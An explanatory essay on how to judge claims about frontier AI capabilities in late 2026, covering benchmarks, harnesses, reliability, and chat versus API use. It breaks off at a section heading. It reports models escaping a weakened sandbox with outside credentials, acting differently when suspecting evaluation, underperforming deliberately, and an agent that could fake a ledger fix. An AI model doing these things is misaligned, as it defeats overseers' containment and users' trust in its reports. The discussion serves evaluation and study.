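# What Frontier AI Systems Can Already Do, and How to Judge It

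## What it means to say that an AI system can already do something

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In December 2026, most of these models come from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and people use them to write software, draft documents, look for security flaws and operate other programs. Claims about how far these abilities go are either present findings or projections. A present finding reports what a named system did under observation, with the date, the conditions and the success rate. A projection concerns a system that nobody has tested or that nobody has built yet. Both are legitimate, but they rest on different evidence, and the sentence "AI can do X" could mean either.

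### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Companies bill by the token and also measure the limits of a single job in tokens. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, has a context window (the amount of text it can work with at one time) of 1,050,000 tokens and can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*.

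Most people use a model in a chat window, but software calls it through an API, a programming interface that lets the caller choose the model, its settings and the tools it may use. The reasoning effort setting controls how much text the model may generate to work on a problem before it answers. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and his *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) reports the cost of the same request at several levels of effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the drawing for 11.55 cents at "high", 17.70 cents at "xhigh" and 88.71 cents at "max". At $40 per million output tokens, that is roughly 2,900, 4,400 and 22,000 tokens for one short request. All three drawings show a recognisable pelican on a bicycle, and the one made at "max" has layered feathers and a wing on the handlebars.

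An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools such as a command line or a web browser, receives the result, and decides the next step. The software that runs the loop and supplies the tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, or scaffold, and it strongly affects how well the agent performs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared agents on a set of software-engineering problems for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, the best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal harness. Strictly speaking, the combination of a model, its harness and its settings succeeds or fails at a task, and "system" is a better word for that combination than "model".

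A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. A time horizon expresses results as the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Testers estimate it from successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. The hour is the time a human expert would need, which may be far from the time the model takes, and the model fails half of the tasks of that length. People misread the measure on both points.

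### The leading systems in December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new top models within ten days in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards (training and filters that make a released model refuse or limit dangerous requests). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and released it to developers, businesses and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It followed with Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November (TecAdmin's 2026 roundup of the month's releases) and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Mediasat 2026, *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17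 November (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*; release date from Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

| Model | Maker | Release (2026) | Intended for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | The hardest technical work | Paying subscribers; API |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Security and biomedical work | Verified organisations; enterprise customers through one security product |
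| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | The hardest long-running projects | API; top subscription tier in the Gemini app |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 12 November | Fast everyday requests | API, with a free tier |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | Complex tasks that run often | API; paying subscribers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | The hardest projects | API; the ChatGPT Work and Codex products, but not ordinary ChatGPT chat |
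| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | Everyday work | Same as Astra |

Google introduced Argon, a fourth Gemini 4 model, on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, though TecAdmin gives its release date as 13 October. Neon has already replaced Argon in the Gemini app. Outside the United States, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. In late November, the community-run list in endoflife.date's *openai api models* included no general-purpose OpenAI model newer than GPT-6.2.

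New models are released so often that any claim about what a model can do needs to include its version number. When Anthropic published its comparison of Fable 5.2 with rival models, it compared Fable with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was no longer OpenAI's best model eight days later.

### Four claims that "can" runs together

The claim that an AI system can build an operating system may mean only that it has done so once. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* relays Anthropic's own account of one such case. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, and over eight days more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code until they had one that boots. If this account is accurate, it refutes the view that no AI system could do such a thing. It doesn't show whether a second attempt would succeed, how many comparable projects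 failed, or how much the engineer contributed.

A stronger claim is that the system succeeds at a known rate. AISI ran most of its tasks ten times per model, and on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Such rates are useful for planning, but an average doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. A model that scores 40% could solve four tasks in ten every time and the other six never, or it could solve every task on four attempts in ten. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates these cases by measuring the success probability of each task. It counts a task as "feasible" for a model only when that probability stays above zero by a fixed margin, which excludes lucky guesses. Tasks with a negligible probability form a "null set", and those in between are erratic.

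Retrying a task helps only if the system has some chance of succeeding at it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.2, fourteen attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. The user must also be able to tell the good result from the bad ones, so a 20% success rate may be quite useful for code that must pass automatic tests and nearly useless for legal advice to a person with no lawyer.

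Another claim is that the system succeeds reliably, meaning that a user can depend on it without checking each result. How high the success rate must be depends on how serious a failure would be. Long tasks also require a higher success rate at each step. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews, lists reliability as a limitation of its own, partly because small errors compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time.

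Reliability also takes many attempts to demonstrate. A system with a true success rate of only 74% would still succeed in ten out of ten attempts about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in a hundred attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of case tested. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives one notation for a capability that makes this restriction explicit, f|_A ≈ g, which means that the model f does what the function g does over the set of inputs A. The statement does not cover inputs outside A. OpenAI added a similar caution to the safety section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

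Finally, "can" may mean that people use the system for this in practice. Evidence of use comes from workplaces, and it may show either less or more than tests do. AISI notes that adoption often lags behind the technology, so an ability may exist for a long time before anyone organises work around it. People also make heavy use of unreliable systems when the output is easy to check. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, spent 2026 hunting for bugs in it with successive Claude models. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said in a statement carried by Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. That is good evidence that the tool is useful to Mozilla, but it doesn't include a success rate, because nobody knows how many bugs Firefox had to begin with.

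### Ability, and what "trying" is for a model

All four claims rely on the idea of an ability, which a system has even while it is not exercising it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on earlier work about human abilities to explain this idea. They first define it roughly: a model has a capability to do X if and only if it "would reliably succeed at doing X if it 'tried'". They call this the conditional analysis of model abilities, then make it precise enough to apply to language models and to comparisons between them.

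The analysis is useful in practice because it separates two questions that a test score mixes together: whether the system would succeed under the right conditions, and whether the test supplied those conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which adopts the same account, distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully.

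The word "tried", which Harding and Sharadin put in quotation marks, is hard to apply to a model. With a person, there is usually evidence of trying apart from the result, such as what she says, how long she keeps at it, and what she gives up for it. Asking a model to do something is weak evidence that it tried, because the model may misread the request, training may have taught it to refuse, or a filter may stop the request before the model receives it. The model's written reasoning, where a tester can look for steps toward the goal, is better evidence. It is still not decisive, because AISI found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when a tester instructs them to.

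If every failure counts as a case of not really trying, no test could ever show that a model lacks an ability. The opposite mistake is to help the model so much that the success is due to the helper. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a way to limit both problems. It defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within stated budgets of work and stated bounds on its input, and it counts separately, as "assistance", any change to the input that makes the target easier to reach. A tester who follows this approach fixes the budget and instructions in advance. The tester can then count the system as having tried if it received a clear request, suitable tools and an adequate budget, no filter intervened, and the record shows work toward the goal. A better harness may still turn the failure into a success later, so a finding of inability applies only to the conditions tested.

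Philosophers have an old objection to analyses of this form. A man with a severe phobia of snakes might well succeed in picking one up if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try, and it sounds wrong to say that he can do it. A model trained to refuse certain requests is in a similar position. Whether it can do what it refuses to do seems to depend on the purpose of the question. For a customer who wants the work done, a model that always refuses cannot do it, but for someone assessing danger, the model still has the ability, and AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested.

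### One failure and one success

Educational testing has a simple model of why a single answer may not reflect a test-taker's ability. Someone who has the skills for a question may still slip and get it wrong, with probability s, and someone who lacks them may still guess correctly, with probability g. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes this model as one of several candidates.

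Suppose a system with the ability to do a difficult programming task still fails 30% of the time, and a system without it succeeds by luck 5% of the time. If the odds are even that the system being tested has the ability, that probability falls to 24% after one failure and rises to 93% after one success. So on tasks that are hard to pass by luck, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure about whether the system has the ability. But a success is very weak evidence about how often a capable system fails, which is what users who want reliability care about.

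If the failures were independent, three in a row would be enough to bring the probability down to 3% in this example. But they often aren't, because all three attempts ran in the same harness, with the same missing tool or ambiguous instruction.

The test itself may also be flawed. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. An incomplete test may fail a correct answer, and an unsound test may pass an output that satisfies the scoring rule without meeting the goal.

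### Inclination and availability

A system's ability to do something is separate from its tendency to do it unasked, and one can rise while the other falls. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Mythos 5.2 was better than Mythos 5.1 at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that it found 89.6% of the known flaws in another Anthropic test, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

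Inclination is harder to measure than ability. A tester can ask a model to demonstrate an ability, but has to wait for an inclination to appear in situations that the model does not treat as a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Findings about inclination also become outdated. AISI found that success on its simplified self-replication tasks, in which a system copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no evidence that any model attempted it spontaneously. Those findings cover models released up to October 2025, and the 39% for Mythos 5 is reason enough not to assume that the lack of evidence for spontaneous attempts extends to the models of 2026.

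Availability concerns what a particular user can get. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable's filters block most biology research and high-risk security tasks such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked security requests. Someone who asks Fable to break into a practice server and gets a poor answer has therefore probably tested the filter or Opus 4.8 rather than the newest model's ability. On tasks that the safeguards rarely block, Fable and Mythos perform almost equally. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.2 with tighter safeguards and, according to TecAdmin, says they restrict some legitimate security testing.

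### Turning "AI can hack servers" into a testable claim

Nobody can check the claim "AI can hack servers" because it doesn't specify a system, and a critic and a supporter could each find an example that suits them. The comparison below pairs it with a claim that someone could check, based on Anthropic's test of how many already published software flaws a model can find again.

| Part | In the slogan | In the testable claim |
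|---|---|---|
| System | "AI" | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Date | None | Results as of its release on 9 November 2026 |
| Access | None | Mythos safeguards, open to verified organisations; highest available reasoning effort |
| Task | "hack servers" | Rediscover 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities |
| Success rate | "can" | 89.6%, or about 1,640 of them |
| Tester | None | Anthropic, which makes and sells the model |

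One column describes a much narrower task than the other. Finding a flaw is an early step in breaking into a server. The attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working exploit, reach a machine that has it, gain control and perhaps escape notice, and the 89.6% measures none of these later steps. The evidence therefore supports a claim about finding bugs, but not one about breaking into servers.

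Anthropic chose the task and scored the results. AISI, the non-profit METR and a firm called Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before release, but the 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's own figure. The flaws were already public and the model's training data run to June 2026, so it may have seen some of them in training, which could have raised its score. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3% on the same test. Mythos 5.2's lead is 8.3 percentage points, or about 150 flaws, and the "10.2%" in press reports is the same gap as a percentage of the lower score. On another security benchmark, CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%, but notes in a footnote that each lab's scores come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

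A claim about servers would have the same six parts but a different task. It would include the system's name, the date, whether its safeguards were on, a description of the harness, the number of attempts, and how many times the system took control of the target machines in a cyber range (an isolated imitation of a computer network). It would also include who ran the test, how much help the system received, and whether anyone was defending the network.

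## Why casual chatbot use understates what these systems can do

Typing a question into a free chatbot tests an AI system once, on default settings, and most users never test one any other way. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2026, and that more than 50 million of them, about one in eighteen, paid. It describes people who run coding agents as "a fraction of that fraction". Most first-hand opinion about AI therefore comes from free chat, which differs from the strongest available set-up in half a dozen ways.

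### What an ordinary chat leaves out

The model behind a casual chat is often not the company's best. Ordinary ChatGPT chat, for example, does not offer GPT-6.2. Defaults also affect which model people use. In early 2026, Anthropic's chat app started with Sonnet, a mid-sized class of Claude model, and paying users could switch to the larger Opus. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that Opus served only 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent for office work, compared with 54% in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Paying chat users came close to the Claude Code share, using Opus 51% of the time in February, as Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition. The low overall share is probably due more to who pays than to deliberate choice.

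A better model makes little difference for many questions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, judged in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that its advantage was in difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who upgrades but keeps asking easy questions could understandably but wrongly conclude that the models are all alike.

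Reasoning effort is usually low as well. In August 2025 OpenAI began automatically routing harder ChatGPT questions to a reasoning model, which users had previously had to select themselves. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025). In December OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and the low-priced Go plan, saying that these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder pointed out that the router also cost OpenAI money. Free users could still select reasoning by hand, but before the router fewer than 1% had done so on a given day. The products have changed since 2025, so the share today may be quite different.

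A chatbot that can't run code must predict the result of a calculation, while an agent can perform it. Chat products have offered code execution and web search for some time, but many people don't use them. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, which large companies buy for their employees, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Even with every tool switched on, a chatbot often lacks what a colleague would ask for first, such as the relevant file, the database behind it or the full error message.

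Casual sessions are short. In the million chat conversations that Anthropic sampled in November 2025 for the January edition of its Economic Index, the average one took an estimated 15 minutes. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a separate Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. How much text a model processes also depends on the task. In the June edition's sample of work conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many as the median, or at least fifteen times as many as an explanation.

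Chat users also tend to take the first answer. To do better, they would have to retry the task and pick out the successes themselves, whereas software can send the same problem to many agents and keep only the answers that pass a check. As an extreme example, thezvi lists an official result for Fable 5.2 in which a team of 1,000 agents produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so nobody had to read the whole proof before believing it.

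The last difference is that casual users often ask questions an older model with web search could answer, which leaves a newer model little room to look better. American adults use chatbots most often for basic information search, according to Axios. In Anthropic's chat app, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because newer users asked about things like sports results and the weather. Benchmark scores show a similar pattern. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best score rose from 94% to 96% on GMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, and fell from 62% to 60% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. But on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific work, Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by about 16 percentage points.

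### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, focused on two of these causes in a post on X in April 2026. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported the post as an explanation of why people disagree so sharply about AI.

His first point was that many people, he thought, had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some time in the previous year and let that experience settle their opinion. The mistakes they laughed at were real, but they came from old or free models, which were very different from the agents professionals were using in 2026.

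Karpathy's second point was that paying does not close the gap by itself, because the gains are concentrated in technical work. This is partly because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a reward. For code, the reward can come from an automatic pass-or-fail test, which a computer can run millions of times without a human judge. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an essay is good. Karpathy added that companies pay well for programming, so the laboratories put most of their people on improving it. As a result, some people accurately report that a voice assistant fumbled a simple question, while others accurately report that an agent restructured a large program in an hour.

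Karpathy offered no measurements, and he is not a neutral observer of heavy use. He told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving instructions to swarms of agents, though he also said that people like him are the most prone to what he called "AI Psychosis". The figures on Opus and reasoning models support his point about tiers fairly well. It is harder to tell how much of the concentration comes from verifiable rewards and how much from money, because code has both. Law might help separate the two, since it is lucrative but hard to check automatically. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 7.2%, up from 6.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.6%. These low scores weakly favour verifiability as the explanation, though this is one benchmark and its scoring may be unusually strict.

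### What a company controls through the API

A company that calls a model through the API makes for itself most of the choices that a chat product makes for its users.

| Choice | Ordinary chat | Software that calls the API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The default, or what the plan allows | Any model the company has access to, chosen for each task |
| Reasoning effort | Default or automatic | Set for each request |
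| Instructions | The provider's, plus whatever the user types | The company's own, which it can test and reuse |
| Tools | Those in the app | Anything the company connects, such as a test suite or a browser |
| Data | What the user pastes, uploads or links | The company's files and records |
| Attempts | Usually one | As many as the company will pay for, in parallel if it likes |
| Budget | A flat fee, or none, with usage limits | A price per token, with a ceiling the company sets |

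The budget limits most of the other rows. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and callers who pay double get output about two and a half times as fast. A job that generates five million tokens costs $200 for the output alone, as much as a month of the expensive subscription Karpathy had in mind. No company could give that much output to each of hundreds of millions of free users.

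People who control these choices don't always pick the strongest setting. Anthropic's advice, as thezvi relays it, is to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, the small Haiku 5.5 for simple high-volume work like sorting messages, and Fable 5.2 only for the hardest technical projects. API customers seem to match the model to the task more closely than chat users. The March edition of the Economic Index found that the share of Opus rose by 2.8 percentage points in API traffic and 1.5 points in chat for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of the people who normally do a task. Much API use therefore runs on models weaker than the most publicized ones, because the job doesn't need a stronger one.

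Companies can also use AI as shallowly as individuals do. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said after the World Economic Forum in January that most of them do (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews held in November with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which is a much bigger undertaking than buying access.

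Anthropic, which is an unusual employer and sells these systems, gives some idea of what the heaviest use looks like. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. They also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. So running more agents in parallel stops being useful at some point, unless something other than a person can check the results.

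### One request, done both ways

Suppose a company's October sales report shows $1,284,300, but the accounting ledger shows $1,241,900. An employee asks a chatbot why a monthly report might have the wrong total. The chatbot suggests five sensible possibilities: rows counted twice, refunds with the wrong sign, numbers stored as text, a filter that hides some rows, or a cut-off in the wrong time zone. The employee now has to investigate them.

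An agent with access to the files starts from the same list but can test it. It opens the report and the script that fills it, adds up the rows and gets the same wrong total, which rules out a faulty sum in the spreadsheet. It then looks for repeated invoice numbers and finds duplicates worth $31,000. Removing them leaves $11,400 of the error unexplained. Next it finds $5,700 in refunds that the script added to sales instead of subtracting. Each of these refunds inflates the total by twice its value, so together they account for the rest. The agent corrects the script, runs October again and gets $1,241,900. Finally, it runs September, which was already correct, to check that the fix hasn't broken it.

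The same model could have produced both results. The chatbot's list included the two actual faults, but the chatbot lacked the evidence to pick them out and a way to act on them. The employee could have made some progress in the chat by uploading the spreadsheet and switching on data analysis, but probably wouldn't have ended up with the script.

Giving an agent this access carries a risk. If it is told only to make the report agree with the ledger, it could meet that instruction by adding a line for minus $42,400. Running the report for September would catch an adjustment the script applied to every month, but not one entered for October alone. Somebody still has to read the change, which is quick here but may not be in a larger system.

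### OpenAI's "capability overhang" and Evans's objection

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang*, from the same month, compares what the tools can do with how typical users use them. These gaps are slightly different, since people could use a tool heavily and gain little.

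OpenAI measured the gap by counting reasoning tokens. A Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as many as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as many per message. The employee figure is probably too low because it excludes the API and the Codex programming agent, where OpenAI's engineers do most of their work with models.

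These numbers compare users with one another and don't measure what the models could have done for the median subscriber. OpenAI concedes that the proxy is imperfect. Someone who wants dinner ideas loses nothing by using few reasoning tokens. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose jobs suit AI would probably do both.

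Technology analyst Benedict Evans takes a harsher view in *How will OpenAI compete?*. He thinks OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks product-market fit, meaning that it isn't yet a product that many customers clearly need. About 5% of users pay, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, there is no particular reason to expect a better model to change that. They may not know what to type into an empty box, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* is also sceptical, arguing that OpenAI's warning doubles as advertising and leaves out the possibility that AI isn't ready for use everywhere.

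Evans overstates the usage figures a little. Fewer than 1,000 messages a year could still be nearly three a day, so it doesn't follow that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. But his main argument seems right about demand. Low use is not evidence of hidden ability, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming its customers. Still, the argument doesn't show that the ability is missing. An agent that can find the error in the sales report has that ability even if nobody asks it to look. And if the chatbot is the wrong product for many purposes, as Evans suspects, people who know AI only as a chatbot are poorly placed to judge what the models can do.

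### Agents have reached ordinary subscriptions

Many subscribers can now switch from chat to an agent with a click, so the divide between the two depends more on how people use AI than on whether they are consumers or companies. Evans complained in his essay that Cowork asked its users to install Git, a tool for programmers. In July 2026, Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and to phones, with an option to run it in the cloud (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*). OpenAI likewise offers its newest models in ChatGPT Work and Codex.

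Anthropic's June edition rates how much of the decision-making each user left to Claude, from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. In the clearest example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. The stronger models in Claude Code don't explain the whole gap, because it was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. However, people who choose Claude Code to write a blog post may already have been inclined to delegate.

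Users who delegate more are also not necessarily more skilled. In the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The advantage was about 3 points when people were compared on the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after further controls for things like model and country. Yet these experienced users handed over whole tasks less often than newcomers and went back and forth with Claude more. They may have learned what to ask for and when to step in. Alternatively, people who got poor results in their first months may have given up, which would leave a more successful group even if nobody had learned anything.

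### Chat can also flatter the model

Anthropic's January edition found that tasks failed less often in chat than through the API, the opposite of what we would expect if chat showed only a weakened version of these systems. It compared a million chat conversations with a million API records from one week in November 2025, most of them involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged 67% of the chat tasks and 49% of the API tasks successful.

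The difference grew with the length of the task. Through the API, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success declined so gradually that the line reached 50% only at about 19 hours, which is an extrapolation. Anthropic notes in its summary of the results that METR, which gives every model the same set of software tasks, put Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon at about two hours.

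Anthropic's explanation is that a person in a chat breaks a long task into pieces and corrects the model along the way. People also tend to bring tasks they expect the model to handle. The 19 hours therefore measures a person and a model working together on selected tasks. A tester should count the person's assistance separately, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a task Sonnet 4.5 could complete alone.

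The API figure is no better as a measure of agents. Each record is a single request and its response, without what came before or after, so it may show only one step of an agent's long job. An agent that fails a test twice and passes on the third attempt might appear in the data as two failures and a success. The comparison is therefore between chats in which a human can correct the model and isolated responses that nobody has had a chance to correct. Claude also judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long it would take a person. Anthropic checked these judgments and estimates against human ratings on small samples and claims only that they are directionally accurate.

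Even with these reservations, the comparison is a reason not to read too much into a good experience in chat. Someone whose conversations with Claude usually end well has seen how the model does with a person watching each step, often on fairly easy requests. The success rate was 78% for help with everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development. Free chat is a poor guide to the hardest work a frontier model can do with tools, time and a way to check itself, but a satisfied chat user may easily overestimate how well the same model would do unattended. A company that automates blog writing has to replace the work a person does over the thirteen rounds that go into a post with tests or a reviewer, or accept the output as it is.

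## Setting up a fair test

In a chat, the settings come with the product and the user steers the model. Before running a test, a tester has to choose and record the model version, harness, tools, reasoning effort, budget, number of attempts, scoring rule and human comparison. The right choice usually depends on what the test is for, and some choices can change a score by tens of percentage points.

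### The model version

A tester should use the version on sale to find out what customers will get, but a version without safeguards is better for judging danger, because the tester could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026, it had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one.

A score that nobody outside the company can reproduce is one sign of a bad choice. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI changed several figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publication. One change raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

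### The harness

Elicitation means finding the harness, instructions and settings under which a model performs best. A model may fail for trivial reasons if testers do too little of this, such as writing commands in a format the harness can't read, but if they do too much, the score may reflect their own ingenuity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to limit both problems. METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set, so testers can't tune the harness to the scored tasks.

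The clearest example of what a harness can do comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each completed level as the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the model's number, squared, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero and later levels count for more, so a total of 60% doesn't mean the model won 60% of the games.

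On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, 55 games that model makers are not supposed to have seen. ARC Prize's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores and costs for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
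|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from earlier in the conversation. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests, and in long conversations it uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary.

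OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol generated about a sixth as much text.

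ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of special harnesses, because they can contain part of the solution. In early tests, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The objection to special harnesses is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because remembering one's own reasoning is useful in nearly any long task, not just these games, and human players do it too.

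Astra's 62.7% is therefore the score to use when comparing it with other models under the same minimal conditions. Sol scored 7.8% in the same Standard harness, so the improvement is still very large. Astra's 99.9% better reflects what it can do on these games when a developer uses the memory features OpenAI built for it, which are documented and open to any API customer. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness.

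### Tools, reasoning effort and budget

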